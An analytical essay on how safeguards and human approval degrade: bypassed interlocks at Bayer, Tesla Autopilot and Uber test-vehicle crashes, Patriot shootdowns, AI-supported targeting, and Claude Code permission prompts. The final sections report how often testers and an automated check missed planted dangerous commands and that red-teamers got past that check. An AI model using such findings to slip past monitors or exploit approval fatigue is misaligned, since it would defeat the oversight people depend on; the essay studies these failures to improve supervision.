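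Bayer later found that an undocumented change in the new control system had stopped the circulation when the system switched from heating to cooling. Bayer and the CSB agreed that full cooling could not have prevented the explosion by then. Neither could the relief system, because its designers had allowed for only a percent or two of methomyl. The two bypassed interlocks were therefore the most important protection.

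Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance explains part of this history, because years of harmless bypasses had made the practice ordinary. But feeding methomyl into a cold, nearly empty vessel departed much further from procedure than starting a few degrees early. The CSB could not determine who decided to do it.

### Who gains control when an interlock is off

The missing hardware on the Therac-25 gave more authority to a program. At Bayer, a person opened the valve after the bypass of an interlock, an automatic device that could overrule the operator. Bypassing it reduced the automation's authority and returned a decision to a person, which on its face is the opposite of a machine acting more independently than its designers intended.

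For 14 hours methomyl flowed into the vessel with no interlock to stop it. The outside operator on the day shift did not know that the vessel was in use, so did not take the sample that could have revealed the danger. The plant was carrying out a hazardous step without the automatic check or the human check that its procedures required. In that respect it ran more independently than Bayer's safety analysis had assumed, but only because supervision had lapsed as well.

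The effect of bypassing an interlock therefore depends on whose commands it restrains. Bypassing one that sits between a program and a valve gives the program more control over the valve. If the interlock restrains a person, bypassing it gives that person more freedom, and the machinery becomes more independent only if people then stop watching it. The Bayer case is good evidence that bypassing interlocks is dangerous, but only partial evidence that it makes automation more independent.

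### Why operators bypass safeguards

People learn to override a safeguard that often interferes without good reason. Suppose an interlock trips falsely once a week and catches a real fault once in 10 years. An operator who always overrides it will be right 520 times for every time he is wrong. A therapist at one Therac-25 clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators could clear most interruptions with a single key. People who use software agents can develop the same habit with permission prompts.

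Poor design can leave operators little choice but to bypass a safeguard. If Bayer's heater could not reach 135°C, operators could not have started the process without bypassing the interlock. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that people often defeat safety devices because a machine has no safe way to do set-up, adjustment or troubleshooting, and that this happens on newer machines as well as obsolete ones.

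Production pressure also matters, even when nobody orders staff to hurry. Bayer's managers had set no deadline for the restart, but staff knew that stocks of methomyl were running down while demand for the product made from it was rising. They were also using up fresh solvent faster than expected, which pushed them to start the recovery equipment, including the residue treater.

Most of the available figures on bypassing safeguards come from German factories. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues did the study *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006) because nobody had reliable estimates. According to DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, about 1,000 experts estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had safeguards that were permanently or temporarily bypassed. KANBrief gives the same percentage for safety devices rather than machines,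 and *One-third of all safety devices are disabled* (2020), a handout from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives roughly the same share of devices. The distinction matters because a machine with ten guards counts as affected even if only one is bypassed.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports a lower figure from a later survey of about 840 safety specialists: people had tampered with more than a quarter of machines, causing around 10,000 injuries a year. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* adds that bypassing and accidents were more frequent where management tolerated the practice. These are mainly specialists' estimates, and people who have seen an accident may be more likely to recall that management tolerated bypassing. They also cover machinery in general, so they do not give a rate for chemical plants. But even if the true share were half as large, bypassing would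 be too common to blame on a few reckless workers.

### When a bypass is justified

Some bypasses make a plant safer. Testing an interlock can require bypassing it, but an interlock that nobody tests may have stopped working years ago. In the earlier example, eight hours of testing a year would add about 9% to the accident rate, if faults were no more likely during those hours, while an undetected interlock failure would multiply the rate by 100. A bypass may also be necessary during start-up, when a process has not yet reached the conditions that an interlock checks for.

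Whether a bypass is justified depends on what replaces the missing protection. Someone who knows why the interlock is there should review the hazard and set an end time. The substitute should not rely on the equipment that might fail. A second person with a separate thermometer could be adequate for an hour, but having the same operator watch the same screen adds very little. Plants with good change control treat even a temporary bypass as a modification that needs approval.

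A bypass that operators need at every start-up is a sign that the equipment or the limit is wrong. AIChE advises companies to ask whether there was a good reason for the bypass. If there was, they should see whether they can modify the machine, and if there wasn't, they should remove the bypass. Bayer could have installed a stronger heater. If a proper analysis had shown that 130°C was safe with the vessel full of hot solvent, the company could have lowered the interlock's setting. Operators wanted to start about 5 degrees below that setting, but switching the interlock off let them start at any temperature. On the evening of the explosion, the liquid was at least 70 degrees too cold when they turned on the circulation.

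## Using driver assistance and test vehicles outside their intended conditions

Drivers could use Tesla's Autopilot on roads it was not designed for without bypassing any safeguard, whereas operators at Bayer had to bypass an interlock before they could feed methomyl into a cold vessel. Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps it at a set speed, or at a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use the steering function only on highways with entry and exit ramps, and to keep their hands on the wheel. But the software worked on almost any road with adequate lane markings, and for years it let drivers take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time.

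### Assisting a driver and replacing one

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Autopilot is at Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The NTSB testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that such a system is itself responsible for controlling the vehicle and avoiding hazards, though perhaps only in certain places or weather.

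A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car may behave much the same on an easy stretch of road, but a Level 2 car relies on its driver to notice when something happens that the car cannot handle. A driver who has gone thousands of miles without needing to intervene has had little practice at noticing such problems and few reminders that it is necessary.

### Williston, May 2016

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S that was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot. Neither the car nor its driver braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that the truck driver should have given way, and that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

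Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing traffic. This limitation mattered because the highway had side roads, unlike a highway with ramps, where nothing crosses.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed a warning seven times, and after six of those it also sounded a chime. The driver presumably touched the wheel each time, because the car never went on to a second chime. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, so in practice Autopilot required only an occasional touch.

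The NTSB distinguished between limits that the software enforced and limits that were given only as instructions. The software would not engage Autopilot unless the driver was wearing a seat belt. On roads without a central divider, it kept the car from going more than 5 mph over the speed limit. The software therefore used the type of road to restrict the car's speed, but not to restrict whether Autopilot was available.

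In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time before a warning and made the steering function shut off after three warnings. The driver could restore it by waiting an hour or restarting the car.

### Mountain View, March 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was following another car on a highway in Mountain View, California. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last six seconds before it crashed. Autopilot steered left 5.9 seconds before impact, into the wedge of road between the through lanes and an exit. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead, so it began speeding up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that the driver had set. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, killing the driver, who had not braked or steered.

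A game was active on the driver's phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with him playing it. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone. Autopilot had warned him earlier in the trip to put his hands on the wheel. It gave no such warning in the final 15 minutes, because it allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel in those conditions.

The driver knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Vehicle data showed that Autopilot had twice before steered left, apparently at the same place, and that he had corrected it within two seconds each time. Despite these failures, he may have believed that he would always catch the next one.

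The highway had ramps and no crossing traffic, so it was broadly the kind of road Autopilot was meant for. But Tesla's on-screen instructions also advised against using the steering function where lane markings were faded, and one of the lines beside the exit was worn. Conditions on a suitable road can change to ones the system wasn't meant for, and Tesla relied on the driver to notice.

The damaged barrier also contributed to the harm. An earlier crash had crushed the energy-absorbing cushion in front of it, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had replaced the cushion.

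### Delray Beach, March 2019

On 1 March 2019 a truck pulled out of a farm driveway in Delray Beach, Florida, and crossed in front of a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot. As at Williston, the car went under the trailer without braking, and its driver died. The road had 34 side roads and driveways within five miles. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the driver had turned on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds.

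| | Williston | Mountain View | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with side roads | Divided highway with ramps and a worn lane marking | Divided highway with side roads |
| Time since the driver last engaged Autopilot | About 6 minutes | About 19 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| Time without hands before the first warning | 1 to 5 minutes | 3 minutes | About 25 seconds |
| Effect of limiting Autopilot to highways with ramps | Autopilot would have been off | None | Autopilot would have been off |

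After Williston, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add software that restricts these systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to develop better ways of detecting whether a driver is paying attention. The crashes show why it wanted both. At Delray Beach the first warning was not due for another 17 seconds, so even a much stricter timer might not have helped. A restriction on where Autopilot worked would have left the driver steering for himself, though he might still not have seen the truck. At Mountain View a restriction by type of road would have made no difference, and a system that detected where the driver was looking would have had the best chance of helping.

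### Tesla's case for leaving the choice to drivers

The other five carmakers told the NTSB what they were doing about its recommendations. Tesla did not formally reply, but during the Mountain View investigation it argued that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

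This view has some merit. Ordinary cruise control works on any road, and people generally expect drivers to use it sensibly. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations, and the car reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel every time they turned Autopilot on.

Driver assistance is weakest where it relies on the driver to stay attentive. Experiments on automation complacency have found that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and a car that steers itself gives the driver less to do than cruise control does. The NTSB wrote that Tesla had built a system "designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse".

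Tesla could also have supervised drivers more closely. European rules required a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe were designed to comply. At 65 mph, a car travels about a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds and more than three miles in three minutes. Even 15 seconds is too long to directly prevent a crash like the one in Mountain View, but frequent warnings may discourage drivers from picking up a phone. Checking for hands on the wheel is also a poor way to measure attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. By 2018, Cadillac was selling a car with an infrared camera that tracked the position of the driver's head.

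### What crash rates can show

Tesla responded to the Williston report by saying that Autopilot "significantly increases safety". It cited a finding by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, that the steering function had reduced crash rates by 40%. After the Williston crash, NHTSA (2017) had conducted an investigation covering 43,781 Teslas and closed it without finding a defect. The 40% figure compared crash rates before and after cars received the steering function, rather than crash rates with the function on and off.

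Tesla has also published figures showing far fewer crashes per mile on Autopilot than in ordinary driving. The difficulty is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent anyway. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on highways with ramps and four times per million miles on other roads. Drivers do 90% of their Autopilot miles on those highways, but only 30% of their other miles. If Autopilot makes no difference at all, the rates will be:

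- on Autopilot: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles
- without Autopilot: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

Autopilot would seem to prevent 58% of crashes. Even if it made crashes 25% more common on both types of road, its overall crash rate would be about 1.6, still roughly half the rate without it. Differences between drivers can mislead in the same way, for example if buyers of new cars with driver assistance are older or more careful than average.

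A fairer comparison would match the road, the weather, the age of the car and, ideally, the driver. It would also need data on the miles people drive with the system on, which the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect from manufacturers. If cars using Autopilot still crashed less often, that would be good evidence that a driver with Autopilot is safer than a driver alone, but it would not show how safe the car is when nobody is watching. Crash statistics leave out failures that the driver corrects, as the Mountain View driver did on two mornings when he steered his car back into its lane.

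A good overall safety record is also not enough to decide whether to restrict the system. Autopilot could prevent many crashes on highways with ramps but cause some on roads with crossing traffic. Restricting it to the highways would then save lives, even though the overall figures were already good.

### The recall and Full Self-Driving

For several years NHTSA declined to check whether manufacturers restricted Level 2 systems to suitable roads. It told the NTSB that it would act if it found a pattern of defects. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur.

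In December 2023, during a later NHTSA investigation into Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled nearly all the cars it had sold in the US with the system. A software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from highways with ramps, but still let them use it there. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened a review of whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

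In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. Tesla blamed the driver alone, pointing out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

By then Tesla was also selling Full Self-Driving, which handles city streets but, despite its name, still required drivers to supervise it. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility, and another in October 2025 after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Restricting a system to certain types of road offers little protection when it is meant to work on most of them, so safety depends much more on monitoring the driver. Tesla began using a camera inside the car for this in 2021. In 2024 it started letting people use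 Full Self-Driving without regularly touching the wheel if the camera detected that they were watching the road. Monitoring their eyes tests attention more directly, but a driver whose hands are in their lap may take longer to intervene.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Five days before the Mountain View crash, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a system that, unlike Autopilot, was meant to do all the driving. Its software would engage only on routes that Uber had mapped. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

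| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 seconds | The car classifies her as a bicycle but does not expect her to enter its path |
| 1.5 seconds | The car classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her |
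| 1.2 seconds | The car recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | The operator brakes |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record it could not work out that she was crossing the road, so it treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. The software was also not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber had trained them for this hazard on a closed course with motorised dummies. The geographical limit kept the car on its mapped route,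 but the car could still meet conditions there that the software could not handle.

Uber had also removed or weakened three protections.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. The emergency braking prevented a collision with Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are a best case, since Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

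Uber added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator. If the system then calculated that braking could no longer prevent a collision, it did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A simple calculation suggests that if the car had begun braking as hard as the software allowed 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber raised the limit fourfold after the crash, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The 4.4 seconds between detecting Herzberg and recognising the danger mattered more. In Uber's own simulation, its revised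 software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

The third protection was a second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another recorded notable events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified recording, and assigned both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more test vehicles. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safety backup. On the fatal trip, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, while her phone streamed a television show. The operator, whom Arizona later prosecuted, said she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no such activity around the time of the crash.

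Each of these changes had an engineering or practical reason, but together they left the operator as almost the only protection against a software mistake. Transport Topics reports that the NTSB also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while probably impaired by drugs. Uber expressed regret and said it would "further prioritize safety", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It resumed testing nine months later with Volvo's emergency braking on, the delay removed, two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph.

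### Who set the intended autonomy

NHTSA had not approved a set of operating conditions for Autopilot, and Arizona had no safety review for companies that wanted to test automated vehicles. Without an official approval, which would normally be the best standard, how independently these cars were meant to act must be judged by what the companies said and did.

Tesla gave drivers conflicting messages about Autopilot. The manual described a system for attentive drivers on certain highways, but the software allowed much more, and drivers learned this through daily use. The name "Autopilot" and an October 2016 promotional video both suggested that the car needed little help. The video stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

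The manual is the best evidence of what Tesla's engineers had designed Autopilot to handle, while the software best shows what the company was willing to permit. At the time of the Williston crash, Tesla might have said that it had not expected anyone to drive for 37 minutes with so little contact with the wheel. By the time of the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB had told Tesla about the problem and recommended a remedy, and Tesla had replied that drivers should decide where to use the system. Tesla still did not intend drivers to stop paying attention, but it had knowingly decided to let them use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, which went beyond anything the manual described.

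Uber's instructions were much more consistent. Operators had to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, and could not use their phones. Uber also filmed each operator and caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. But it checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed any of the Tempe operator's recordings.

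## When human approval becomes a formality

Uber's operator in Tempe had to watch a car that usually drove itself without trouble, and take over within seconds if something went wrong. In other systems, a person must approve each action before the machine carries it out. The person officially controls the outcome in both cases. But someone who has approved hundreds of sensible actions may stop checking them, which leaves the decision to the machine even though it still waits for approval.

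### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this kind of supervision is so difficult. Engineers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they still leave the operators every task they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over if it fails.

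An operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, using skills they no longer practise. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over knows much less.

Earlier experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Managers can make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

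Approving a computer's decisions is harder still. If engineers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person approving its decisions has no good standard for rejecting them. The computer may also weigh more factors in less time than anyone could, so the person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or at least practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice in their ordinary work.

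### How steady automation affects attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others.

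After about 20 minutes, participants who had other tasks besides monitoring were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently in both cases.

The second result is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, since no session lasted longer than that, but it suggests that complacency is partly a way of dividing attention. Someone with two other jobs will naturally spend less time watching a machine that behaves the same way every time. Uber created this situation when it made one operator responsible for both monitoring and recording.

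A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. It used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exact opposites) to 1 (identical). With more automation, people generally performed better while the automation worked (average tau 0.51), but worse after it broke down and they had to do the task themselves (−0.34). They also tended to be less aware of the situation as automation increased (−0.29).

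Both effects on performance were stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. They averaged 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Of the four functions that engineers can automate, deciding therefore seems to be the one that people most need to keep practising.

The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured what happened after a breakdown. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The method also took into account whether differences were statistically significant, but not how large they were. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because they consider such systems essentially unpredictable.

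### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot batteries use radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles and shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. The contractor had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in much more crowded skies, where it was easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

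In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched on Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to take part directly in each engagement. The Army regarded Patriot's performance as a triumph and kept using automatic mode. It also shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley argued against this course in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on it.

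During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. One battery misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and another misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

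The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because no enemy missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents, though it often had too little data to establish exact causes:

- The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
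- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly aircraft. An operator who knows only that the software classifies 99.99% of friendly aircraft correctly will trust it far too much.

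Operators were also poorly prepared to question it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied", much as Bainbridge would have expected. According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgement. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses.

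### An order to get ready

The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to give people more control. After the Tornado was shot down, they wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode because they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

According to Hawley, radar interference then caused the system to detect a ballistic missile that wasn't there. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18.

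The commanders had added a human step before launch, but the person who performed it did not realise he was deciding to fire. A record of the engagement would include an order given by a human, even though no human had decided to shoot.

The Army board found that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley had predicted such accidents and is hardly neutral, but the Defense Science Board's finding about training supports this defence of the crews.

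Patriot's history only partly fits the idea of drift. Hawley writes that operators moved "by degrees" from mainly running the system to mainly supervising it. But switching to automatic mode in 1991 was a large, visible step, and the Army received warnings afterwards.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts argue more broadly that decades of small additions to air-defence systems have reduced the human role in decisions about targets. They catalogue the systems' automated features and examine the Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of three airliners, including Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The shootdowns are good evidence of how human control can fail, but they cannot show how often operators correctly overruled the same kinds of system.

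The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, but adding human approval can delay launches. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required that it specifically authorise every Patriot launch. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the requirement was never tested against one. Hawley still favours near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks, provided that crews have the expertise to know when not to trust the system.

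### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

An automated system can also recommend targets and leave people to decide whether to attack. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

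Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

A pace of a thousand targets a day does not by itself show that approval was a formality. It works out to one target every 86 seconds, but seven people working in parallel around the clock could spend 10 minutes on each. Whether approval was a formality depends on how many people reviewed the targets, whether they saw evidence that did not come from Maven, and how often they rejected a target. Without those facts, neither the officials' account nor Palantir's reply is enough to decide the question.

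### Approving an AI agent's commands

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action. This does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the actions were bad. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan requires one decision about the whole task, while permission prompts can require dozens about technical details. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but not that they are good at spotting dangers in them, since they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

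A controlled test measured how often people reject dangerous commands when asked for permission. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

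Anthropic also put the same commands through an automated check, a separate program that judges each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked 89%, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from that:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
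| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the automated check, 943 dangerous commands would have been stopped instead of the 937 stopped by the check alone, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as good at catching these as they were at catching dangerous commands in general. Multiplying the failure rates of the testers and the check, as engineers do in layers-of-protection analysis, would therefore overstate their combined protection.

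The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because the code was not theirs and a mistake would not have harmed them. The test also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic built the check, commissioned the test and benefits if people leave its agent running for longer. It says business customers who use the check produce about 25% more code changes.

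These are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to real users. They do less to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start of a session. Repetition is the obvious explanation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so they may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

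### Users who switched the prompts off

Many users had already stopped approving actions one at a time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed Claude to run programs in languages such as Python, which gives it nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Like the operators who bypassed Bayer's interlocks, these users had removed an interruption that rarely seemed useful.

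In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic staff had already told the developer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" at the company used this mode.

The new default raised Claude Code's intended autonomy closer to the level many users already allowed. Changing a rule to match practice can make unplanned drift look like a deliberate policy, but Anthropic also replaced the safeguard that people were skipping and tested the replacement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the new check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

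Anthropic's February 2026 study gives a more favourable picture of human supervision, because experienced users, who relied more on automatic approval, also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder takes a less favourable view in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing that these users "don't intervene much more often" than newcomers.

Users' reasons for interrupting the agent partly support both readings. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users were clearly paying attention, but mostly to whether the work was going well. A user who quickly stops an agent that has misunderstood the task can still approve a command that deletes the wrong files.

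Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder tasks done through its developer interface. They appeared to take part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

### Does a human in the loop preserve control?

Companies and governments often promise to keep "a human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve a system's decisions or can overrule them. This preserves control only if the person would notice a bad decision and stop it. The earlier chemical-plant example assumed that an operator responds correctly to nine out of 10 alarms, which reduces accidents by 90%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions reduces accidents by only 13.6%, so an analyst who assumed 90% would underestimate the accident rate by a factor of more than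 eight.

Approval that has become a formality can do harm because other people rely on it. Designers may leave out an independent safeguard if they believe that a person checks every action. Hawley writes that US air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control" for about 20 years, though nobody clearly defined the term. Developers and commanders could treat the requirement as satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

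People can still be useful supervisors. In the 1993 experiments, participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Claude Code's users pushed back on more than a third of its plans. People seem to do much better with a few decisions that they understand than with hundreds of small ones. A person may also know something that no automated check can detect, such as that a hospital ward is about to lose power. But the quality of supervision depends on how the job is designed, and simply requiring a person doesn't settle that design.

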